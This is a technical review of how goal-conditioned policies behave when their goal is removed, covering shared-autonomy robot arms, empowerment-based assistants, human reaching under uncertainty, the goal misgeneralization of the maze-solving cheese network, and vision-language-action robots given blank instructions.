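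The program updates its belief about the user's goal by Bayes' rule. A joystick movement raises the probability of the goals it would help the robot reach efficiently. The program leaves the robot's own movements out of this calculation. Otherwise it could move the robot towards a likely goal, count that progress as evidence of what the user wanted, and become more confident without any new input from the user.

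If the user doesn't touch the joystick, the probabilities stay the same and the arm moves to the position with the lowest expected cost. This is a working example of a machine that heads for a central position when it doesn't know its goal, because Javdani and colleagues gave it a list of objects and programmed it to minimise the expected cost of reaching them.

Ten people with experience in robotics tested the belief-weighted program. Each used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with this program and once with one that predicted a single target. People finished faster and moved the joystick less with the belief-weighted program, but they didn't prefer it. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the single-target program) to 7 (preferring the belief-weighted one), which was not a statistically significant preference. One participant disliked feeling that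 the arm had a mind of its own.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder task in which belief-weighted help was more popular. Twenty-two people used a joystick to move a robot arm and position its fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so pointing the fork downwards usually meant switching control modes. The fork had to point downwards for every bite, so the program could help with this before it knew which one the person wanted.

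The predicting program took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help. With the belief-weighted program, the whole positioning task took 18.5 seconds on average. People also succeeded more often with the belief-weighted program than with the predicting program, and ranked it higher.

When the camera slightly mislocated a bite, the program kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot as the user tried to correct its position. The program's belief covered only three recorded locations, and the place the user wanted was not one of them.

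In a third experiment, people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. The belief-weighted robot never came within 8 cm of a person's hand, whereas a robot that predicted the person's next box and then committed to a plan did so 0.44% of the time. But the task took 65.9 seconds with the belief-weighted robot, compared with 60.6 with the predicting robot and 58.6 with a robot that followed a fixed order.

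Later work has focused on which candidate goals to consider and how much to assist. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) calls the choice of candidate goals critical and separates it from inferring which one the person has in mind. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains one network to both infer the goal and decide how strongly to assist. It also relaxes the assumption that the designer supplies the list of goals in advance.

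### Keeping a person's options open

An assistant can avoid using a list of goals if it tries to increase the person's empowerment instead. The empowerment of a state s over T steps is

max I(A₁…A_T ; S_T | s),

the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can produce between a sequence of actions and the state it leads to. If actions have no random effects, this is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in T steps. The table gives that number for the maze.

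| Steps allowed | From the hub | From a middle square | From an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 or more | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Over one or two steps, the hub has the highest empowerment. Over four or more steps, all squares have equal empowerment, because it depends on what can be reached within the time limit, not on how long that takes. The hub still has the highest average goal-reaching value at γ = 0.9, so an assistant that maximises empowerment may behave differently from one that uses the belief-weighted rule.

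In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. In their first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a small grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal.

| How the assistant chose what to do | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
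|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Inferred the goal from all squares | 90% | 50% |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block and gave no further evidence, so the assistant never corrected its mistake and, like the robot at the hub, was stuck waiting for information. The empowering assistant did not get stuck this way, but it was slower. When the person started in the centre, its successful trips took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for an assistant that inferred the goal from a correct short list.

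Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A program called a copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. It was trained with an empowerment bonus, roughly estimated by simulating ten random flights from the current state and measuring how widely their final positions varied. People landed successfully in 33% of games with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The empowering copilot mostly slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer.

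When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the craft never landed. Du and colleagues attribute this to too much emphasis on stability. We should also expect hovering from an assistant that puts options above everything else, since landing uses up the player's options.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by a team at UC Berkeley and Princeton, uses a different measure called "effective empowerment". This is the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. The assistant therefore adds nothing by opening a door that the person never goes through. The team estimates effective empowerment with neural networks that learn how much more likely a future state becomes once the person's action is known.

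The team also proves a connection between effective empowerment and reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward,

where β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least some average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable and that γ is close enough to 1. Real people's goals are rarely spread so evenly.

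The team tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferred rewards | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random actions | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

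Du and colleagues' method scored much lower than random actions in the cramped room. It also did worse than random in the block-moving task when there were five or more blocks. An assistant that estimates someone's options poorly can evidently hinder them.

An assistant that acts on a perfect estimate can still work against what a person wants. The team gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves fewer options for holidays. An assistant that protected the family's options would oppose the decision.

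### Handing over at a decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a coding assistant. They assume that predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that code and then stop. To build training examples, they cut a human-written program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, so it tends to stop near a decision state, where the programmer's intention matters most.

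In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant used the probability threshold to learn where to stop, and did not need to estimate the value of each possible program.

Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated grids. They trained the assistant to help the user and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even with the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't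 always do more harm.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes replacing mutual information with a direct measure of how well people can achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI would need a model of how people act given each goal, but wouldn't need to know which goal they have. This measure is closer than mutual information to the average goal-reaching value that defines an option-rich state.

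### Reaching before the target appears

People often have to move before they know their goal. *Motor planning under uncertainty* gives the example of a baseball batter. A pitch can arrive in 400 milliseconds. Reaction time and the swing take up most of that, so the batter has to start moving after seeing only the first 10–20% of the ball's flight.

In laboratory experiments, people see two possible targets and have to start reaching before learning which one is correct. They often start by reaching between the two. One explanation is that the brain prepares a movement to each target and unintentionally averages them, much as a network trained on squared error averages left and right turns. The other is that people deliberately aim between the targets to make later corrections easier.

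*Hedging Your Bets* (Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer, 2015) showed that the second explanation is workable. Its model predicts intermediate movements when an optimal controller moves the hand while the decision about the target is still in progress. But averaging predicts them too, so the path of the hand alone can't show which explanation is right.

Changing the speed can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the targets are 20 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the correct one lights up when the hand is halfway there. A hand that went straight ahead must then move 10 cm sideways. A hand that headed for one target must move 5 cm sideways if the guess was right and 15 cm if it was wrong. If the hand has time to move 12 cm sideways, going straight ahead always works, but if it has time to move only 8 cm, going straight ahead always fails. Guessing works half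 the time in both cases.

In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) varied movement speed. Participants aimed between the possible targets only at slower speeds, where doing so measurably improved performance. If they had been averaging the movements to each target automatically, they should have continued at higher speeds. Automatic averaging could still explain the result with the added assumption that people average only when moving slowly, but deliberate hedging predicts it without that assumption.

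In *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017) used grip force instead of speed to separate the explanations. Participants reached while holding an object that a robotic device pulled sideways with an elastic force. A reach to either side needed a strong grip, but a reach down the middle needed only a weak one. Averaging the plans for the left and right targets would produce a middle reach with a strong grip, since both plans include one, whereas a single plan for the middle path would use a weak grip. Nashed and colleagues concluded that the results favoured a single optimised movement over averaging.

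## A maze-solving network with the cheese removed

The neural network in this section plays a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Its input is a picture of the whole maze, with no separate input for the goal. Unlike most of the people and assistants in the last section, it has no set of possible goals to work from. The cheese is a few yellow pixels, and an experimenter removes the goal by deleting them from the picture.

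Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained several versions of this network by reinforcement learning for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese, which ends the episode. In the version later researchers have studied most, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares during training. At test time it could be anywhere in mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares.

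Every training picture contained cheese, so a maze without any is outside the network's training data, like the building without its charging dock in the earlier example.

### Finding the way to the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. To test for this, they use the agent's route to estimate the probability that it was pursuing some goal rather than following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, this probability was above 99% for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

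"Goal" here describes behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a broader definition and states that the model doesn't need an internal representation of a goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked whether agents that missed the intended goal had simply become incapable. Their scores on a substitute goal, which played no part in training, suggested that they could still pursue it competently.

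When Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the corner throughout training, the mouse later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. Ignoring the cheese had not reduced its reward in training, because the corner and the cheese were always in the same place. With a 5 × 5 region, reaching the region is not enough to get the reward, so the network has to use the cheese's position for at least the last few steps.

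Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the 5 × 5 version in 5,239 mazes. In each, the cheese lay outside its old region and the mouse came to a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

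- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most for the predictions, and leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%. Leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than one percentage point.

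An ideal policy would depend only on the number of steps, not on straight-line distance through walls, because a longer walk delays the reward. The team's longer online account, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, shows that this network departs from that ideal. In one maze the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner. The team also warns against describing the network as simply choosing between the cheese and the corner, since in some mazes the mouse goes to neither.

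### Where the mouse goes without cheese

Mini and colleagues deleted the cheese from 100 mazes. For each square, they calculated how strongly the network favoured the direct path there from the start. If the path takes t steps, the score is

(π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_t|s_t))^(1/t),

the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves. A path on which every correct move has probability 0.9 scores 0.9 whatever its length, although the mouse would complete a five-step path without a mistake 59% of the time and a twenty-step path only 12% of the time.

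Squares closer to the path from the start to the top-right corner generally had higher scores. So without cheese, the mouse tends to head for the region where the cheese used to be.

The score measures the mouse's direction of travel, so a square it passes through can score as highly as one where it stops. The test therefore doesn't show where in the top right the mouse ends up or whether it stays there.

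Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined individual mazes in more detail. In one without cheese, the network moved the mouse up with a probability above 80%. The network might simply have favored going up, so they built a maze in which the mouse could go up but the way to the corner was to the left. The network moved the mouse left with a probability of 96%, which suggests that it was heading for a place rather than repeating a direction.

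They also tested a mouse already in the top-right corner, with the cheese in the bottom left. The network assigned a probability of about 51% to moving down and below 10% to moving left, which was the way to the cheese. We can't tell from a single position whether the mouse would wander off or return. The network has no memory, so it responds the same way whether the mouse has just arrived or has already searched the corner.

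### Hiding the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also found a way to make the network ignore cheese that was still in the picture. They recorded the activity in a middle layer when the mouse was at the start, once with the cheese and once without. The difference is the "cheese vector":

c = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start).

They then subtracted c from the layer's activity wherever the mouse was in the maze. At the start, this gives exactly the activity without cheese, because A(cheese, start) − c = A(no cheese, start). At any other square, the activity also depends on the mouse's new position, so subtracting c may not have the same effect as removing the cheese.

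In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. According to the online account, the mouse then ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues compared the subtraction with actually removing the cheese in individual mazes. The mouse behaved the same way in two of their examples and differently in a third, and they say such differences occur in a few mazes.

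A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to hide cheese at a particular location, rather than reduce a general tendency to move toward it. This would also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the network was already detecting the cheese.

The team built a similar "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version of it whose top-right end reached farther up. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. The method could largely switch off the response to cheese, but not the default tendency to go to the corner.

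### Is the corner a central state?

Whether the corner is central depends on which goals count as possible. The table gives average distances, calculated for this report, in a 25 × 25 grid without walls.

| Place | Average steps to cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 | Average steps to cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Top-right corner | 4.0 | 24.0 |
| Middle of the 5 × 5 region | 2.4 | 20.5 |
| Middle of the whole grid | 20.0 | 12.5 |

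With the cheese removed, the mouse goes towards one corner of the maze because training put every goal there. This is evidence against the idea that a policy without a goal heads for the middle of its environment. If the cheese could be anywhere, the corner would be one of the worst places to wait.

The result doesn't rule out a narrower version of the conjecture, in which the policy heads for a state that is central to its training goals. Those goals were all in the top right, so the middle of that region is close to each of them. Copying ordinary trips, searching for hidden cheese and waiting for cheese to appear would all take the mouse to the same region.

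These explanations predict different behaviour only once the mouse is inside the region. If the mouse were waiting, it would stop near the middle, but if it were searching, it would visit square after square. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse stops short of the corner and another in which it settles towards the bottom right. Both mazes contained cheese, and two examples are too few to decide between the explanations.

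### Changing where the cheese used to be

Changing the training goals should change what a network does by default. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, placing the cheese in regions that ranged from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15. As the region grew, the networks got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

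Mini and colleagues repeated their statistical analysis on the networks with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the two networks with the smallest regions because these never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In all 13 remaining networks, the mouse was less likely to go to cheese that was farther from the top-right corner.

This fits a default learned in training, but the control is incomplete because every region touches the same corner. The comparisons also used mazes with cheese, so they don't show where each network goes without it. The 15 × 15 network would be the most informative to test without cheese. The middle of its region is 14 steps from the corner and 10 from the middle of the grid, again ignoring walls, so a mouse that waited close to its training goals would stop well short of the corner. A stronger control would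 be to train with the cheese in another corner and check whether the default moved there.

Langosco and colleagues varied the goal distribution more directly in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the character generally ran to the end and ignored coins elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the character ignore it much less often.

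CoinRun also shows that a policy can run past the states with the highest estimated value. Training uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and removing the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the character ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached it.

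### Steering the mouse away from its default

Mini and colleagues identified eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer whose activity follows the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

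With the cheese removed, the researchers could often send the mouse to a chosen square by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in one of these channels. Success declined with the square's distance from the path to the top-right corner. When they copied in activity from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse still usually went to the top right.

The mouse's default behavior explains this more simply than the idea that squares near the path offer more options. The mouse already tends to walk along the path, so reaching a square near it requires a smaller change. When Mini and colleagues divided each steered score by the score without steering, the ratio was above 1 at every distance, so steering helped everywhere.

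*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) found a possible mechanism in the network's last convolutional layer. In training-like mazes, high activity in one channel almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel could become active because the way to the top right was up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, modifying this channel raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. Most of the failures remained, but the default of heading for the top right evidently depends partly on signals that helped the network find cheese in training.

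### Other features that act as a goal

Removing one object may not remove everything the policy treats as a goal. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference and traced it to the colour channel the agent had learned to use to detect its target. Training had not determined which channel it would use. If only the line were removed, this agent could therefore still pursue the gem.

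The layout of a maze can have a similar effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and their choice was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, much as an explicit goal input would.

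The mouse's choice can be predicted from three distances, which is consistent with this proposal, although almost a fifth of the predictions are wrong. On this view, deleting the cheese removes one goal signal but leaves others, such as the position of the top-right corner. The network would then be more like a robot with one of its several goal inputs masked than like NoMaD with its only goal image hidden. Similarly, when a language-instructed robot is given a blank instruction, the scene alone may still indicate a task.

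## Language-instructed robots given blank or meaningless instructions

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a sentence. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and outputs movements for a robot arm. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

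Standard demonstrations always come with an instruction, so a blank instruction falls outside a VLA's training data. How the robot responds depends on how well the scene predicted the task in training and on whether the network learned to use that correlation.

### What the scene gives away

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with only small changes to the objects' starting positions.

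Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain what the instruction adds in three of the suites. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe the fourth, which mixes several kinds of longer task.

| Suite | How its ten tasks differ | Does the scene identify the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ten different goals in one scene | No |
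| Object | A different object to pick up, each with its own set of other objects | Yes |
| Spatial | The same goal with different starting placements | Yes |
| Long | Longer and more varied tasks | Yes |

If the ten Goal tasks are equally likely, the instruction gives the robot log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information that it can't get from the scene. In the other suites, the instruction adds almost nothing to what the robot can get from the scene.

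The chance success rate on the Goal suite is 10%. A robot that always completes the same task scores 10%, because that task is the requested one in a tenth of the trials. A robot that picks a task at random and completes it also scores 10%, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### Removing the instruction at test time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, gave several VLAs an empty instruction. One was OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts movements by regression. Its success on the Object suite hardly changed, and Fei and colleagues reported significant degradation only on the Long suite. They suggest that long tasks require more guidance from the instruction.

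This experiment helped to explain the effect of rewording the instructions, which lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second smallest drop among seven kinds of change to the tests. A robot that ignores its instruction would be unaffected by rewording, so the relatively small drop does not by itself show that the robots understood language well.

Grant and colleagues ran the blank-instruction test on five VLAs. The table gives the success rate with the correct instruction, then with an empty one.

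| Model | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | not reported | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 87.6% → 28.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | not reported | 83.0% → 67.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

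Every model with a Goal result did far worse there than on the suites where the scene identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT's 12% on Goal is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' statement that only long tasks suffered significantly. Xie and Alanwar, who appear to cite the same experiment, describe a large loss on Goal. In all three accounts, OpenVLA-OFT barely needs an instruction on Object.

Two SmolVLA checkpoints responded very differently to a missing instruction. One failed all 500 Object trials without an instruction, even though each Object scene identifies its task. The other, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded in 82% of the easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one.

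These are success rates, so they don't show what the arm did when it failed. SmolVLA may have stood still, wandered or carried out the wrong task. GR00T's 0% on Goal does rule out its having completed one of the ten tasks every time, since that would have scored about 10%.

Grant and colleagues also tested π0.5 with instructions not to do a given task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model can use an instruction to select a task without acting on the instruction's full meaning.

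### Which task the robot does instead

Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and recorded which task the robot completed, not only whether it completed the requested one. In some episodes they gave the robot the correct instruction, and in others they gave it the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They also degraded the wording in six steps, from the original sentence to gibberish and an empty string.

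On the Goal suite, the robot followed the swapped instruction in 97% of episodes when the sentence was intact or paraphrased, 74% when only the content words remained, and 67% when words were missing. With gibberish or an empty string, the rate fell to between 10% and 13%.

In those last episodes, the robot carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. It completed the requested task only when the request happened to match the default task.

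On the Object suite, the robot completed the scene's original task in 97% to 100% of episodes, even when the instruction was gibberish or clearly named another object in view. It followed instructions naming another object in at most 1% of episodes.

The Spatial suite was in between, with 61% to 64% success under unreadable instructions. Some tasks nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed.

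These results came from policies trained on one suite each, so Xie and Alanwar also tested a single policy trained on all four. Under unreadable instructions it scored 10% on Goal, 82% to 86% on Spatial and 100% on Object. The suites ranked in the same order as before, so the ranking doesn't depend on having a separate policy for each suite.

If the ten Goal tasks have similar numbers of demonstrations, a policy trained with goal dropout should instead vary the task it performs, sometimes opening the drawer and sometimes moving the bowl.

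Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5, like OpenVLA-OFT, fell back on one default task when the instruction was blank. OpenVLA-OFT may do this because it predicts a single movement and so can't choose at random between tasks, but that wouldn't explain π0.5, which samples its movements. The blank instruction may affect the inside of the network much as one particular instruction does, although their experiments don't establish this.

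Grant and colleagues showed that the skill is still available when the instruction is meaningless. When they replaced the instructions on the Goal suite with equally long strings of function words, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 trials. They then added a single fixed direction, calculated from the difference between the real instruction and the filler, to the network's activity at the instruction's positions in an early layer.

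Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 for the real instruction and 6 for a random vector of the same size. The method resembles the vector that hid the cheese from the maze-solving mouse, but it adds a goal instead of removing one. Related edits worked on three of the other four VLAs but not on OpenVLA-OFT.

### Two different figures for π0.5

Xie and Alanwar repeated their tests on π0.5 in 5,400 episodes and found a much smaller effect on the Object suite than Grant and colleagues did.

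| Suite | Grant and colleagues, main test | Grant and colleagues, smaller test | Xie and Alanwar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 31.6% | 22% | 62–72% |
| Spatial | 55.0% | 62% | 76–79% |
| Goal | 5.8% | 6% | 7–12% |

Grant and colleagues used an empty instruction, whereas Xie and Alanwar report a range for unreadable instructions, which included gibberish and an empty string. A network may respond differently to gibberish than to an empty string, because gibberish still fills the places where an instruction would be. But if that range covers both, the use of an empty string can't explain the whole gap.

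Random variation is also too small to explain the gap. With 50 trials, a score of 22% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 35%, far below 62%.

The main test ran each of its ten tasks 50 times, always starting a given task from the same arrangement of objects, so its 500 trials provide less information than 500 independent trials would. If the starting arrangement largely determines whether the robot succeeds, the repeats add little, and the test is not much more informative than ten independent trials.

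This leaves the checkpoint and the evaluation software as plausible causes. π0.5 has several fine-tuned versions, and the two SmolVLA checkpoints show how much results can depend on the version. Neither study ran both set-ups. The low score on Goal is therefore well supported, but the Object score for π0.5 can be relied on only for the checkpoint and test that produced it.

Wulff and Cangelosi's *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) provides some evidence that the type of corruption matters. They sampled 10,000 recorded steps from the Long suite and measured how far the predicted movements of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 departed from the demonstrations. An empty instruction greatly increased this error in both models, while an instruction that named an object missing from the scene increased it much less. The error was measured at single steps, so it doesn't show how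 many tasks the robots would have finished.

### Training without instructions

Blanking the instruction at test time shows how much a trained policy depends on it. Researchers have to train a policy without instructions to find out whether the robot needs them.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) hid the instruction from a policy throughout training and testing. Their first experiment used 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark. The policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same type of policy with instructions. The scene alone was therefore enough to achieve nearly the same success rate.

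They then trained both kinds of policy on all four LIBERO suites.

| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The policy trained without instructions is unconditional. It scores 9.8% on Goal, which is chance level, but it could have reached that score by repeating one task or by spreading its choices over all ten.

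This policy's 90.2% success on Spatial shows that the scene contains enough information to complete most of the tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 managed only 58% and 55% there when Grant and colleagues blanked their instructions. The architectures differ, so the gap is only a rough measure, but it suggests that much of the loss came from the networks' response to an unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. On Goal, the scene lacks the necessary information, and both kinds of policy score close to chance or below.

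Lian and colleagues also trained a policy without instructions on two large collections of real robot demonstrations. Its final training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions, but it failed almost every trial in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data. They conclude that the policy had learned visual clues that don't carry over to new scenes. Some models may not fail this way, since Park, Kim and colleagues cite observations in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) that SimplerEnv tasks can often be completed without an instruction.

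### Why a predictable scene can replace the instruction

Lian and colleagues explain the shortcut with the same rule that underlies classifier-free guidance. If s is the scene and g the instruction, Bayes' rule gives

π(a|s,g) = π(a|s) p(g|s,a) / p(g|s).

If every training scene with a particular set of objects comes with the same instruction, the scene determines the instruction, so p(g|s) and p(g|s,a) are both 1. Bayes' rule then gives π(a|s,g) = π(a|s), which means the policies with and without an instruction are identical on the training data.

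The same point can be made in bits. The goal information in an action can't exceed the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing the scene:

I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S).

On the Object suite, the right-hand side is close to zero. Lian and colleagues call this "information collapse" and argue that it prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction.

That conclusion is too strong because the equation applies only to combinations of scene and instruction that occur in the data. A network that identifies the task from the scene can fit those combinations as well as one that uses the instruction. The two networks differ only when someone blanks or swaps the instruction, which never happens during training.

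The models fall at different points between these extremes. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost entirely like the first network, and SmolVLA's LIBERO checkpoint behaves like the second. π0.5 mixes the two behaviors. When Xie and Alanwar swapped its instruction, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

Xie and Alanwar tried to create the shortcut deliberately. They trained a new policy on the Goal suite with a coloured square painted in the corner of every image. The square's colour, one of ten, identified the task perfectly, so the policy should have learned to use it if the shortcut requires only a scene that predicts the task.

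When the square matched one task and the instruction described another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task that matched the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the original network could already use instructions, and these were enough to fit the demonstrations, so training put little pressure on it to learn about the squares as well. The square was also small and unlike anything a robot normally needs to look at. An arrangement of objects, by contrast, is a clue the network already represents, because the robot has to look at the objects to move them.

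A robot given a blank instruction tends to complete the most likely task for the scene, if its network has learned which tasks go with which scenes. The training data determine which task usually goes with each scene, much as the placement of the cheese determined where the mouse went. The network's earlier training influences whether it learns that connection or relies on the words of the instruction.

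A network can contain information about the instruction without using it, so finding that information is poor evidence that the robot will follow the instruction. Grant and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity in the late layers of each VLA, and these identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, even in models whose behaviour hardly changed with the prompt.

In the Goal scene, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 finished a task by default, as the simulated kitchen arm did when its goal was masked. Neither waited in a position from which it could start any of the ten tasks. Finishing one task may even leave the robot with fewer tasks it can do, since a bowl on the stove is no longer where it starts in the other demonstrations.

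### Reaching for an object that is gone

Zhou and colleagues give individual examples of robots that continue with a familiar task when it no longer makes sense. In one, the robot arm's original task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the arm followed nearly the same path and picked up the bottle.

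They then restored the instruction and removed the bottle. The arm reached to where the bottle had usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a failure to check whether the object exists before reaching for it. In the training demonstrations, the bottle was always present and in nearly the same place, so a policy could fit them by learning a path to that location. Such a policy has not been trained to search for the bottle or to give up.

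These examples come from one task and have no success rates, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how common it is. Other tests also suggest that location matters. Fei and colleagues found that several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target's position changed. When Zhou and colleagues moved targets by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

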